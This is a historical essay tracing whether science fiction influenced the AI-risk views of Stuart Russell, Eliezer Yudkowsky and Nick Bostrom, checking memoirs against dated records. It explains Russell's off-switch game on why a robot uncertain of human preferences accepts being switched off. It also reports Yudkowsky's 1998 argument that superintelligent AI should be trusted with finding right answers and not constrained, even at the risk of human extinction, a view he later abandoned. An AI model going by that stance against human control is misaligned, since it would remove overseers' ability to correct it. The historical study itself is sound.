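The second remark is Russell's, but the first is the reporter's. The words about a field that endangers its own species come from *Human Compatible*, where Russell uses them about 2014, when he first committed himself to the view in print, and not about his childhood. De Quetteville joined that line to one from the interview and supplied the connection between them. Russell may have agreed with it in conversation, but it doesn't appear in his quoted words.

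Russell's statements are still decent evidence that he was exposed to science fiction, since they go against his interest. But he made them late and gave no title or author, and a stranger could have guessed that a boy who was programming computers at eleven read science fiction.

If the stories did give Russell the worry, it took a long time to show. Russell writes in *Human Compatible* that at thirteen he had a programmable calculator and "just wanted to make it intelligent". It held programs of at most 36 keystrokes, so he got access to a supercomputer at Imperial College London and wrote a chess program on a stack of punched cards two feet high. He took a doctorate in AI at Stanford and became a professor at Berkeley in the mid-1980s. By his own account, he only became convinced in 2013 that superhuman AI was possibly the most important question facing humanity. If stories had taught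 him as a boy to fear intelligent machines, he probably wouldn't have spent four decades trying to build them without showing alarm.

Russell's reading could have influenced him less noticeably, by making the idea seem less absurd when he met serious arguments for it. De Quetteville's phrase "no great shock" suggests something like this. But Oren Etzioni knew Asimov's work well enough to borrow a title from him, and still found the same idea too remote to work on. Finding out whether science fiction makes people more receptive to concern about AI risk would take evidence from many readers, not just Russell's memory.

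### A question from a campus novel

Russell does name one novel that made him think about where his field was going, though it is not science fiction. His parents had sold their house in Birmingham to David Lodge, an English professor who wrote comic novels about academics. Russell read two of them, *Changing Places* and *Small World* (1984). Their characters move between fictional versions of Birmingham and Berkeley, and Russell had just moved from Birmingham to Berkeley himself. In *Human Compatible* he jokes that "someone in the Department of Coincidences" was telling him to pay attention.

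Russell remembers a scene in which a young literary scholar stands up at a conference and asks a panel of famous theorists what follows if everyone agrees with them. They have no answer. The TV Tropes page on *Small World* summarises the scene the same way and gives the question in almost the same words. Russell says it occurred to him that someone could ask the leaders of AI a similar question: "What if you succeed?"

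This is much better evidence than the remark about childhood reading. It is specific, Russell volunteered it, and a stranger would never have guessed it. The 1995 edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, his textbook with Peter Norvig, also ends with a section headed "What If We Do Succeed?", which opens with Lodge's scene, so Russell did not invent the connection in 2019. The textbook gives the question as "What if you were right?", which is not what Lodge wrote, so Russell and Norvig were probably quoting from memory. The 2019 book gets closer to the original.

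But the 1995 edition doesn't settle the order of events. Textbook writers often open a section with an anecdote, and Russell might have had the question first and remembered the scene afterwards. Our only evidence that the scene came first is *Human Compatible*. His dates also differ slightly. In the book, the thought comes to him when he is new to Berkeley, in the second half of the 1980s, but he told Desmond (2019), in *An interview with Dr. Stuart Russell*, that he had been thinking about the problem on and off "since the early 90s".

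If Russell has the order right, Lodge's novel prompted his question, but it can't have been the source of a claim about AI, because the scene makes none. In the novel, the question embarrasses critics who care more about winning arguments than about the truth. Russell kept the form of the question and used it to ask about the consequences of reaching a goal. In 1995 he and Norvig drew no firm conclusion from it, noting that the outcome might be good or bad.

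Lodge did not influence Russell under Quentin Skinner's conditions, because Russell could have found the same question in Turing, Wiener or Good, and could easily have thought of it himself. But Lodge may have influenced him under the looser standard, since without *Small World* Russell might have asked the question later, or might not have put it in a textbook that a generation of AI students used.

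### The talk and the film

In April 2014 Russell published an article on superintelligent machines with three physicists, Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. It appeared in the Huffington Post on the weekend that the film *Transcendence* opened in the United States, and a version under Hawking's name followed in the Independent. In the film Johnny Depp plays an AI researcher whose mind is uploaded to a computer and then outgrows human control. They begin the article with the film and warn that it would be a mistake to dismiss highly intelligent machines as mere science fiction. Someone who looked only at the date might conclude that the film had prompted the scientists' concern.

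Russell's account of the previous months rules that out for him. In November 2013 he gave a talk at the Dulwich Picture Gallery in south London to mostly retired people without scientific training. He listed five candidates for the biggest event in the future of humanity: we all die, we all live forever, we invent faster-than-light travel, a superior alien civilization visits us, or we invent superintelligent AI. He argued for superintelligent AI, because it would help with most of the others. He ended by saying that it would be the most important thing ever to happen to people and "perhaps the last event in human history".

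That line reappears in the article in slightly different words, along with a comparison from the talk in which aliens announce that they will arrive in a few decades and humanity hardly reacts. Russell had not seen *Transcendence* when the publicity began. In April a radio network called him at a conference in Iceland to ask about the film. He had read only summaries and reviews, because he was living in Paris, where it would not open until June. He saw it in Boston on his way home.

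The date of the talk comes from Russell's 2019 book, and a recording or programme would be stronger evidence. But Russell is unlikely to have invented the place, audience and month he gives, because they are easy to check.

The four authors used *Transcendence* as an illustration and as an occasion for their article, since a newspaper is more likely to print an article about AI in the week a film about AI comes out. They also used it as a contrast, because they wanted readers to separate the danger from the film. The film supplied a little vocabulary too. They mention that machines might repeatedly improve their own design, credit Good with the idea, and add that Vernor Vinge called the result a singularity and Depp's character calls it transcendence. None of this shows that the film changed what Russell believed.

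The aliens and faster-than-light travel in Russell's talk are science fiction. He uses the aliens to make a point about neglect, and the argument would work without them. But they suggest that Russell, who read a lot of science fiction as a child, still uses it when he has to explain something to people outside his field.

### The Paris Metro

Russell traces his best-known idea to a piece of music. He told Quanta Magazine, in *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020), that he had joined a choir while on sabbatical in Paris and was listening to Samuel Barber's *Agnus Dei* on the Metro to rehearsal one evening. It struck him then that the purpose of AI was "in some sense the aggregate quality of human experience". He reasoned that a machine should try to improve people's lives, and would have to learn how because it could not know in advance.

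The reports agree on the train and the music but differ on the date. Quanta Magazine puts the episode in 2014, a few months after researchers startled the field with a program that taught itself to play Atari games. *AI and Uncertainty*, an article in the magazine Skeptic, places it on a winter evening that year. De Quetteville, writing between 2019 and 2021, dates it to "nearly 10 years ago", which would be 2012 at the latest. De Quetteville was probably rounding, as both reports that name a year give 2014.

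The accounts differ more over what came to him on the train. In the Quanta version, the music gave Russell the aim, but he still wondered how a machine would learn what people value. A few months later, he and Nick Bostrom discussed inverse reinforcement learning, a method Russell had developed in 1998, at a meeting on AI governance at the German foreign ministry. An ordinary reinforcement learning system receives a reward, such as the score in a game, and learns which actions increase it. An inverse one watches someone act and infers the reward they are pursuing. Russell saw that a machine unsure of human preferences could use the method to learn about them. "That was where the two things came together," he said.

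The later versions omit the conversation with Bostrom. In de Quetteville's article, the whole thought arrives "in a flash", including the machine's ignorance of what people want. Interviewed for *AI and Uncertainty* in the autumn of 2022, Russell said that "a key part" of the Paris epiphany was realising that the machine's uncertainty about human objectives is permanent. These accounts may still be true, since in every version the question of how a machine would know came up on the train. But over about three years, an insight from a later conversation seems to have become part of the story. People often simplify a story when they retell it, and journalists short of space simplify it further.

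Like the professor's image of monkeys, the music may have accompanied the solution without producing it. Russell already had the method from 1998 and had spent his career on how an agent with limited time can act well. Before the winter of 2014, he had also decided that superintelligent AI might be humanity's last event, which gave him a problem to solve. *Agnus Dei* may have made him think about human experience one evening, but he would probably have reached the same approach without it, perhaps some months later.

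If the year 2014 is right, the Dulwich talk came before the train journey. Barber's music therefore cannot explain why Russell was worried about AI, though it is part of the history of his proposed solution.

### Three principles and Three Laws

Russell sums up his solution in three numbered principles, and Isaac Asimov's robot stories are famous for three numbered laws, which he first set out in full in 1942. Quanta Magazine describes Russell's principles as "echoing" Asimov's laws "but with less naivete", and Singularity Weblog's *Stuart Russell on Artificial Intelligence* calls them "Russell's 3 Laws". In Aventine's *The Likelihood and Risks of Superintelligent Machines*, a podcast episode from about 2021, the host, Kurt Andersen, began to say that the three rules had reminded him of Asimov, and Russell interrupted to call the resemblance a "complete coincidence".

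| | Asimov's law | Russell's principle | Technical background to Russell's principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A robot may not injure a human being, or let one come to harm by doing nothing. | The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible. | Economists' theory of rational choice, which describes what people want as preferences between possible futures |
| Second | A robot must obey human orders, unless they conflict with the First Law. | The machine starts out uncertain what those preferences are. | AI's turn in the 1980s to reasoning under uncertainty |
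| Third | A robot must protect its own existence, unless that conflicts with the first two laws. | Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about human preferences. | Inverse reinforcement learning, 1998 |

Asimov's three laws and Russell's three principles are both short rules about how machines should treat people, and both put human beings first. They have little else in common. Asimov ranks his laws, so that each gives way to the ones before it, while Russell's principles are parts of one design and none overrides another. Asimov's laws are also instructions to the robot, but Russell told de Quetteville, "My... principles are not laws for robots to follow." He offers them as a guide for the people who design the machines.

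Asimov's robots and Russell's machine differ most in what they know about their goals. Asimov's robots have their laws built in, and many of the stories are about laws that conflict or words whose meaning is unclear. Russell's machine has no complete statement of its goal, and he thinks this makes it safe. Russell explains in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that AI researchers gave up in the 1980s on the idea that a system could know for certain the state of the world or the effects of its actions, but they went on assuming that it knew its objective. His second principle drops that assumption.

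He and his colleagues worked out the consequence in a small mathematical model, the off-switch game. A robot, Robbie, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel room for a woman, Harriet. Robbie thinks the room's value to Harriet is somewhere between −40 and +60, with every value equally likely, so simply booking it has an expected value of +10. Doing nothing is worth 0. Robbie can also ask Harriet first and let her switch it off. There is a 60 percent chance that she wants the room, in which case it is worth 30 to her on average, and a 40 percent chance that she refuses and the result is 0. Asking therefore has an expected value of 0.6 × 30 = 18, which is higher than 10.

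In general, asking can't do worse than the better of the other two options, as long as Harriet knows what she wants and answers accordingly. The advantage disappears only when Robbie is already certain of her answer. So Robbie accepts the off switch because it learns something from her decision. One of Asimov's robots would accept it because obedience outranks self-preservation. The two robots behave alike, but a reader could not have got the calculation from Asimov's stories.

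The content of Russell's principles therefore clearly fails Skinner's conditions. Russell could have found all of it in economics and his own field, and he had helped to develop one part sixteen years before the train journey. Even on the looser standard, there is no sign that he would have thought differently about preferences or uncertainty if Asimov had never written.

For the form of Russell's principles, however, "complete coincidence" is hard to accept as it stands, because he certainly knew Asimov's laws. The 2010 edition of his textbook with Norvig sets them out and discusses how a programmer might implement them, suggesting that a modern system would weigh probabilities and finite costs instead of obeying absolute rules. In his April 2017 TED talk, *3 principles for creating safer AI*, Russell (2017) used Asimov as a contrast his listeners would recognise, remarking that his own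 first principle breaks the law that a robot must protect its own existence.

Asimov quite likely influenced how Russell presented his idea. Russell was proposing rules for robots to audiences who had heard of only one other such list, Asimov's three laws, and in 2017 he compared his own list to it. Knowing the laws doesn't prove that he copied their number, since lists of three are common and he may have had three things to say.

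Russell's podcast remark probably shouldn't count as a denial. Andersen replied "I'll bet", as if to a joke, and Russell had already joked about coincidence in *Human Compatible*, when writing about David Lodge. Even if Russell meant the remark seriously, it was a two-word reply to someone else's suggestion, made about four years after the TED talk, and he had a reason to keep his mathematics separate from a famous set of stories. The remark deserves little weight under every rule above.

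In the rest of the conversation, Russell doesn't seem to be hiding his reading. When Andersen brought up HAL, Russell explained in his own terms that HAL kills the crew because it has an objective and fears that they will interfere with it. He said that film-makers often ask him how people could outwit a superintelligence, and he has to tell them that by definition they couldn't. He also said that he had been looking in science fiction for a picture of people living well alongside much more capable machines, but that writers had always found such futures hard to imagine. Elsewhere he was blunter about what the genre gets wrong, telling Carroll in *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans* that it was "a huge mistake" to picture a superintelligence inside the head of a single robot, when it would more likely draw on computers across the whole cloud.

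A draft from 2014 or 2015 could help settle what Asimov contributed. If Russell first listed his ideas as two or five points and later rearranged them into three, that would be strong evidence that he had the Three Laws in mind.

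## Eliezer Yudkowsky's reading, checked against what he wrote at the time

Eliezer Yudkowsky's story can be checked against far more writing from the time than Stuart Russell's. Russell published little about the dangers of AI before 2014, so much of his story relies on memory. Yudkowsky was writing about superintelligence on the Extropians' mailing list at seventeen, and the list's archive survives.

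### Why a dated record beats memory

Charles Darwin's debt to Thomas Malthus, who argued that populations tend to outgrow their food, is the standard example. In the autobiography he wrote in 1876, Darwin said that in October 1838 he "happened to read for amusement Malthus on Population", and that it "at once struck" him that favourable variations would survive and in the end form new species. In a notebook entry dated 28 September 1838, he named Malthus and wrote of "a force like a hundred thousand wedges" that drives living things into the gaps in nature. He had already decided that species change and was looking for the cause, so a historian can see which of his beliefs Malthus altered.

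Darwin's notebooks also show that, after almost forty years, he remembered the right book but thought the discovery was tidier than it was. He got the date wrong by a few days, which hardly matters, but he also did not write down the whole theory at once. His September entry is mostly about species crowding each other out, and he took about two more months to put the argument in its short general form. In the autobiography he also claimed to have begun by collecting facts "without any theory", although he filled the notebooks of 1837 with theories.

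Avery Wiscomb applied the same method to a founder of AI itself, Herbert Simon, who helped write the Logic Theorist, one of the first AI programs. For *A Humanities-Centered History of Early AI* (2021), Wiscomb worked through about 37,000 documents from Simon's papers and compared his writings with about 450 books from his library. Wiscomb concludes that literature and the humanities "profoundly shaped" Simon's science. The archive is good evidence of what Simon had available to read, but some of the argument depends on interpretation. In one chapter, Wiscomb interprets Simon's first book, on how organisations make decisions, through the Greek and Roman tragedies Simon loved. Such a likeness is weaker evidence of influence than a dated note. Simon also discussed free will with the writer Jorge Luis Borges, but that conversation took place in 1970 and so cannot have shaped the Logic Theorist,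 which ran in 1956.

The dated record for Yudkowsky consists mainly of his messages to the mailing list. The archive copies are stamped November 2002, so he can't have revised them to fit his later account. He gave that account in a series of posts called "Coming of Age", most of which he wrote in September 2008. GreaterWrong (2008), a mirror of LessWrong, lists several of them on consecutive days. In one, *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, he warns that memory is fallible and that he doesn't trust his own reconstruction. He adds, "Don't ask me to read my old writings". Where the posts agree with his messages from the 1990s, then, he was probably not copying from them, which makes the posts more useful as a test.

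The posts on the website Read the Sequences may differ from what Yudkowsky first published. Someone edited them after 2013, since they refer to his institute by the name it adopted that year.

### Books at nine, eleven and sixteen

In *Raised in Technophilia*, posted on 17 September 2008, Yudkowsky names Jerry Pournelle's *A Step Farther Out* as a major childhood influence. He read it at nine, in 1988 or 1989. Pournelle was a science fiction novelist, but this book is nonfiction and defends technology against people who predicted famine and exhausted resources. Yudkowsky took from it that scientists and engineers were the good side in a very long fight. He became suspicious of anyone who said that technology has risks as well as benefits, because he assumed they wanted either applause or more regulation.

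At eleven, Yudkowsky meant to spend his life on nanotechnology, the building of materials and machines atom by atom. He mentions this in *My Childhood Death Spiral* but doesn't say where he got the idea. The most likely source is Ed Regis's *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition*, a journalist's tour of people who hoped to freeze the dead, copy minds into computers and rebuild matter. It came out in 1990, the year Yudkowsky turned eleven, and Yudkowsky wrote in 1998 that he had grown up with a copy. Regis's subjects included Eric Drexler, the engineer whose *Engines of Creation* (1986) made nanotechnology famous, so Yudkowsky could have learned of Drexler's ideas through Regis even if he had not read Drexler.

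Both books are nonfiction. Yudkowsky also read a great deal of fiction, though he rarely says at what age. By the end of 1998 he had referred to Neal Stephenson's *The Diamond Age*, Greg Egan's *Permutation City*, two of Vernor Vinge's novels, and the Culture, a society run by benevolent machines in Iain M. Banks's novels. His early plans for the future owed a lot to stories. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, a message to the list, Yudkowsky (1998) says he had wanted to be uploaded and walk "through my favorite worlds of SF and fantasy", build his own planet, and explore the galaxy without dying.

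He wrote that at eighteen, when he had no academic reputation to protect, and he was explaining why he had outgrown these wishes. The passage is good evidence that fiction gave him a motive, but none of the wishes involves superintelligence.

### Page 47

Yudkowsky came across the idea of the Singularity in Vinge's *True Names and Other Dangers*, a 1987 story collection from Baen Books. According to his 1998 message, he was reading a library copy when he reached the second paragraph of page 47, which says that when people create intelligences greater than their own, history will reach "a place where extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied". He thought first that Vinge was right, and then that he knew what he would do until he died. He published an essay on the subject within months, so he was probably sixteen when he read the page.

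The passage on page 47 is almost certainly not part of a story, although the critics' case looks strongest here because Yudkowsky found his life's work as a teenager in a book of science fiction. He quoted the passage at length in a March 2000 letter to the programmers' magazine *Dr. Dobb's Journal*, and Yudkowsky (2001) reposted the letter to the list. In the passage, Vinge speaks for himself, describing how he tried to extrapolate technology and found himself "precipitated over an abyss", as he says happens whenever people try to imagine minds superior to theirs. Hugo Book Club Blog's *A Tribute to Vernor Vinge* (2024) gives the same words as Vinge's comment on "Bookworm, Run!", a story he wrote in high school.

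The book's layout also indicates that the passage on page 47 is most likely Vinge's introduction to "True Names", in which he looks back at the preceding story. Author Wars' *True Names ... and Other Dangers* records that each story has a short, untitled introduction by Vinge, and Worlds Without End's *True Names ...and Other Dangers* lists "Bookworm, Run!" first and "True Names" second. *Bibliography for Vernor Vinge* (Vinge, 1993) gives the length of "Bookworm, Run!" as 14,000 words. At about 330 words to a page, that fills a little over forty pages, so the first story ends and the second begins at roughly page 47.

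It is therefore nonfiction by a novelist, which leaves the question of where he got the idea. Vinge told Strange Horizons, an online magazine, that he first used the term "singularity" in this sense in 1982, on a panel at an AI conference, but had written stories about such things before then, the earliest being "Bookworm, Run!" (1966). In the passage on page 47 he describes the difficulty he met when writing. An author can follow a technology forward only until it produces a mind cleverer than the author's, and after that cannot know what the mind would do.

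A critic could fairly say that Yudkowsky got the idea of the Singularity from Vinge, a science fiction writer who had run into it while writing stories. It would be wrong to say that he believed in it because it happened in a story. The first charge is milder because Vinge's note gives a reason that readers can assess without believing anything in the stories.

The influence itself is well supported. On 18 November 1996, in a message headed *Sites*, Yudkowsky announced his essay "Staring into the Singularity" and described it as an attempt to bring home "the utter incomprehensibility of beings smarter than human". This supports the 1998 account because it is Vinge's version of the idea, in which the future becomes impossible to understand, rather than I. J. Good's, which is about machines that design better machines. If he had not read page 47, Yudkowsky would probably still have met the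 idea soon afterwards, because by November he was on a mailing list whose members discussed it.

In both his 1998 account and his 2008 one, Yudkowsky says he knew at once what he would do with his life, but the tone differs. In 1998 he wrote that the sentence had altered his world. In *My Childhood Death Spiral* he asks whether it was "a thunderbolt of revelation" and answers "Nah", since the idea was simply obvious once he saw it. The 2008 post doesn't name Vinge, and in the edited version Yudkowsky meets "the concept of intelligence explosion", not the Singularity, so a historian who had only that text would look for the source in Good and miss the library book. The same editing that updated the institute's name probably changed the term.

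### From speed to safety

At seventeen Yudkowsky wanted superintelligence as soon as possible. By his mid-twenties he thought it would be deadly unless people solved a hard problem first. His later accounts compress this change, but his messages from the time show it happening in stages.

| Date | What he did | What he expected of a superintelligence | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1996 | Published "Staring into the Singularity" | Beyond human understanding, and good | Dated message |
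| 1997 or 1998 | Argued about nanotechnology and first saw extinction as a real risk | Good, and needed before nanotechnology arrived | Memory, 2008 |
| September 1998 | Wrote "Singularity, Breaker of Dreams" | Ethical, though it might kill everyone | Dated message |
| December 1998 | Rejected Nick Bostrom's proposal to build moral drives into it | Ethical if left to find the right answer | Dated message |
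| 2000 | Began work on a fallback morality | Probably ethical, but in need of a safeguard | Memory, 2008 |
| 2001 | Published a long design for "Friendly AI" | Safe if its designers get its goals right | Dated text |
| 2002–2003 | Gave up what was left of his earlier view | Dangerous by default | Memory, 2008 |

The slogan in the 1996 announcement was "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" Ten days later, Yudkowsky sent the list a copy of a letter headed *Nanotechnology*, which explained why he expected the Singularity soon. He had sent the original to someone he had read about in *Fortune* magazine.

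Yudkowsky's arguments in the letter were arithmetical. He started from computing power doubling every eighteen months. Once computers do the research, he argued, each doubling should take eighteen months of their own time, which a computer running twice as fast gets through in nine months of ours. The doublings then take 18 months, 9 months, 4.5 months and so on, so computing power becomes infinite after three years. He put the brain at 10¹⁷ operations a second and the computers of 1996 at 10¹², a gap of about seventeen doublings, or twenty-five years. Adding the three years gives his forecast of about 2025. In the same letter he called these arguments "totally implausible", as too optimistic in one respect and too pessimistic in another. He also called the scenes in *The Diamond Age* unlikely, because superhuman minds would arrive before nanotechnology became so familiar. He told his correspondent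 that human history would end in less than thirty years, and gave no sign in the letter that he thought this was bad.

By his 2008 account, Yudkowsky first noticed that humanity might not survive during a debate about nanotechnology weapons. Other enthusiasts were sure that defence would be easy and talked of impregnable walls of diamond-like material. He pointed out that diamond doesn't stop a nuclear weapon and that attack had beaten defence since 1945. He concluded that people should hurry to build superintelligence before anyone could build nanotechnology weapons. He already wanted to build superintelligence before the debate.

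In September 1998, Yudkowsky was still sure that "the Powers", his name for superintelligences, would be ethical, but he was no longer sure that this would stop them taking people apart for their atoms. He thought simple efficiency might require it. He accepted this calmly, asking "Is it so horrible if humanity dies giving birth to something greater", and said his commitment to the Singularity would barely change whether the chance of this was 0 or 90 percent. At eighteen he already believed that a superintelligence might kill everyone, but he did not yet believe that this would be a mistake.

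In 2008 Yudkowsky accurately described a bad argument he had made about ten years earlier. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* he recalls arguing in 1997 that if life has no meaning, no choice matters, so that possibility can be ignored when making decisions, and that if life does have a meaning, a superintelligence will find it and act on it. Yudkowsky (1998) reasons the same way in *Singularity Analysis*. He gives a moderate probability to life being meaningless and says that this possibility cancels out of decisions about how to spend effort.

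His recollection omits an important exchange, however. On 6 December 1998 Yudkowsky (1998) replied on the list to Bostrom, who thought a very intelligent being might recognise what is good without being moved to do it. Bostrom wanted people to build strong moral drives into such machines, including a high value on human survival. Yudkowsky called this "exactly the wrong answer". He asked Bostrom to define "human", and warned that a rigid definition might keep people alive for aeons, forbidden even to relieve their boredom. He argued that any error in the initial values would either cancel out or grow, and that if errors grew, the best outcome would be a world of "twisted, insane genies obeying every order". He put the chance at 1 percent that such constraints would lead to paradise where the alternative was extermination.

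Yudkowsky thus understood the danger of a badly stated goal more than a year before he began working on safety, and he used it as an argument against controlling the AI. He proposed instead to program the AI to look for correct answers and to trust it with them.

He places the change of mind in 2000. In *That Tiny Note of Discord* it begins when he wonders whether some people would prefer an AI not to kill them even if life is meaningless. They would then have reason to oppose his project and support someone else's, and he thought he had proved that no such conflict could be legitimate. Brian Atkins, who was paying for his institute, might well be one of them, and Yudkowsky did not want to take money from someone who would regret giving it. So he tried to specify a fallback morality in terms a programmer could use. He says his reasons for trying hardly mattered, and that working on the details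 changed his mind because for the first time he could not rely on the machine to find out what was right.

Yudkowsky describes this as a thought he had on his own, but Bostrom had proposed in 1998 building in moral values. In *My Childhood Death Spiral* an unnamed "someone", who may be based on Bostrom or another critic, asks Yudkowsky how he knows that a superintelligence will be moral. Russell's later accounts of his evening on the Metro also leave out a conversation with Bostrom. People can easily leave others out of such stories without meaning to mislead.

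Yudkowsky published his long text on Friendly AI in 2001. The LessWrong wiki page *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* dates the whole change in his views to roughly 2000 to 2003. This fits a notice on his website, where he calls everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete". Posts such as *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (30 September 2008) describe the last stages. By 2016 he was asking the economist Bryan Caplan to accept as a premise that AIs "are not automatically nice", which Caplan (2016) did. At nineteen, Yudkowsky had rejected much the same premise when Bostrom offered it.

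### Did fiction explain the interest but not the worry?

One possible compromise between the two sides of the dispute is that science fiction led Yudkowsky to become interested in superintelligence, and argument led him to fear it. These dates make it possible to test that idea.

The part about fear holds up well. By December 1998 he knew Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) in detail. SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor* summarises its plot, in which an AI wakes after five billion years and destroys or absorbs millions of civilisations. Vinge calls the godlike minds in his galaxy Powers and the region where they live the Transcend. Yudkowsky borrowed both words, writing of "the Powers" and of the "Transcend Point" at which an AI's self-improvement begins to sustain itself. But he still wrote that the Powers would be ethical, even though the destroyer in the novel is itself a Power.

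In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky used novels as labels for possible futures, not as forecasts, and gave each future a rough probability. He called the future in which the superintelligences leave and people remain on an untouched Earth "*Marooned in Realtime*". He rated the setting of *A Fire Upon the Deep* "not plausible" and said he could not see how it would happen outside science fiction.

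Yudkowsky was unworried in 1998 and designing safeguards in 2001, but he had read much the same fiction at both times, so the fiction alone can't explain the change. As far as the documents and his memory show, the new developments were a debate about weapons, objections from people he respected, a donor he didn't want to wrong, and an attempt to write morality as a program.

The 2008 posts don't mention a film that frightened him, but this is weak evidence because they are lessons about how to reason, and such a film would have had no obvious place in them. The message to Bostrom is a greater difficulty because it contains two images that could come from stories. Genies come from folk tales, and people kept alive and safe until life is unbearable resemble the people in Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), whose robots protect them from every risk. But Yudkowsky mentions no story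 there, and anyone who tries to define "human" for a computer may run into the same trouble. Stories may have helped him imagine how a badly stated goal could go wrong, but in 1998 that led him to oppose constraints on AI.

Science fiction may also have delayed Yudkowsky's worry about AI, an influence that neither the critics nor the defenders have in mind. In *Raised in Technophilia* he says that neither Pournelle nor science fiction is to blame for his errors, and that his own personality filtered what he read. By the rules that applied to Russell, such a denial counts for little, but the details he gives are better evidence. Pournelle often warned that one careless mistake with a pressure suit kills you, but in the novels this happened to minor characters, while the hero usually survived. Yudkowsky came away confident that the future would survive even if individuals died. In another post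 he mentions "science fiction exalting the siblinghood of sentience" among the tastes of his youth, though he denies that it led him astray.

The part of the compromise about interest needs more correction. Yudkowsky read science fiction throughout his childhood, and until 1996 he planned to work on nanotechnology. The page that changed his plans, page 47, was not part of a story. Fiction gave him the wishes for immortality and new worlds that made a vast change in the future attractive, and it was presumably why he borrowed the book.

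Yudkowsky's belief in fast self-improvement may have come more directly from a novel. Page 47 contains nothing about machines rapidly improving themselves, but in his letter of 2000 he credits the opening pages of *A Fire Upon the Deep* with showing that minds with enhanced intelligence are better at enhancing intelligence. He doesn't say when he first read the novel. If he read it before November 1996, it could be a source of the belief. However, his earliest known argument for the belief is the sum about doubling times, and Vinge had also put the idea in nonfiction, where *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) describes "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control".

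### Generalizing from fictional evidence

Yudkowsky later wrote the best-known argument against letting stories shape beliefs about AI. In October 2007 he published an essay called "The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence". He wrote it because more than half the people to whom he mentioned advanced AI replied by bringing up *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

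1. People who have seen a film use it as if it were a historical case. They don't believe that the events happened, but they ask whether building a clever AI didn't lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as they might ask about a war in some other country.
2. Storytellers choose events because they make a good story. Bostrom had observed that films hardly ever show humanity going extinct suddenly and without a fight, although this may be much likelier than a heroic victory over robots.
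3. A forecast spreads its probability over many outcomes, and a story has to pick one and fill in the details. Every added detail makes the whole less probable.
4. Vivid examples affect people's estimates even when they know that the examples are invented.
5. Therefore a story is not evidence about how AI will turn out, and starting a discussion from one distorts it even for people who reject the story.

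Each uncertain detail makes a story less likely to be right. If a story depends on ten independent details, each 80 percent likely to be right, the chance that all ten are right is about 11 percent. Yudkowsky made the same point to the science journalist John Horgan, who reported it in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*. People often misjudge such combinations. In a 1982 experiment, one group of professional forecasters gave a higher probability to a Russian invasion of Poland together with a break in diplomatic relations than another group gave to the break alone, although the combination can't be more likely than the break.

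The premise about vivid examples was the weakest when he wrote it. He relied on experiments in which briefly seeing a word shifts people's judgments, and many such results have since failed to replicate. The studies by Elizabeth Marsh and her colleagues, in which readers picked up false facts from short stories, support him better. His conclusion is also narrower than it sounds, because he allows that an author's choices tell us a little about what the author expects. His rule therefore doesn't count against page 47, where Vinge says directly what he expects and why.

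In the essay, Yudkowsky gives an example of treating fiction as evidence himself. Someone in a discussion had argued from *Marooned in Realtime* that linking brains to computers would not make people much cleverer, because the most advanced character, Tunç Blumenthal, didn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that Tunç had lost most of his hardware, then realised that he was defending a forecast with facts about a fictional character. By then he had been arguing about superintelligence for eleven years. He had made a milder version of the same mistake in 2000, when he wrote that the opening of *A Fire Upon the Deep* "shows" how minds improve themselves.

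Yudkowsky's rule is therefore evidence that he was aware of fiction's pull, not that he was free of it, and his confession about Tunç is evidence that he felt it. Elsewhere he keeps his distance from films. His 2001 text on Friendly AI includes an interlude on movie clichés about AIs and a section that treats a political uprising of machines as absurd. He told Horgan that AI in film was "universally awful", with *Ex Machina* the nearest to an exception. But films are easy for him to reject, since he thinks they get the danger wrong. The Tunç episode involved a writer he admired, and he noticed the mistake only after making it.

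We also can't learn from the essay what moved him in 1996, because he wrote it after he had changed his mind about nearly everything except the importance of superintelligence. Yudkowsky's rule seems to have worked like the key that Marsh's readers pressed whenever they spotted an error. It let him catch a particular mistake as he made it, but it couldn't correct whatever he had absorbed at nine or eleven.

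## Influence passed through other people: Nick Bostrom and Jaan Tallinn

Eliezer Yudkowsky read Vernor Vinge, and the evidence points to a particular page. Nick Bostrom says he read no science fiction when he was young, and Jaan Tallinn says that essays brought him to AI risk. If both men are right, anyone who claims that fiction shaped their concern has to show that its influence came through other people.

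### When influence carries along a chain

A story influences someone indirectly when it changes what other people say or write to them, and without that change they would have come to an idea later, held it differently or not held it at all. They need never have heard of the story. If a story moved Anna, and Anna's argument moved Ben, the story may or may not have influenced Ben.

*WarGames* could influence people who never saw it. The film made Ronald Reagan worry about computer break-ins, and he asked General John Vessey about them. Vessey came back a week later and told him that the problem was much worse than he thought. In September 1984 Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers. An official who spent the next year carrying it out may never have seen the film, but he was acting on the worry it had given Reagan, and without the film he would probably have started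 later.

Influence does not always pass from one person to another through a third. Isaac Asimov's three laws quite likely led Stuart Russell to present his ideas as three principles. Suppose those principles then persuade a student of Russell's that a machine should be uncertain about its goals. The student is persuaded by the reasoning about uncertainty, which Russell did not get from Asimov, and would have come to the same belief if Russell had listed two principles or five.

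Long chains of influence need extra caution because every link has to hold, so each uncertain link makes the whole chain less likely. Nobody can put real numbers on the links between Vinge and Tallinn, but a chain can easily be implausible even when each link is plausible.

### Bostrom's "No"

In *Interview with Nick Bostrom*, Raskin asked Bostrom whether he had read science fiction when he was younger. Bostrom answered "No" and said he still wasn't that into it, though many of his friends and colleagues were "big science fiction aficionados". The interview is undated but most likely took place in the spring or early summer of 2026. Bostrom speaks in the past tense of running the Future of Humanity Institute, which Oxford closed in April 2024. He also talks of perhaps watching the football World Cup final "when that happens". The interview was online by 23 June 2026, and the final took place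 on 19 July.

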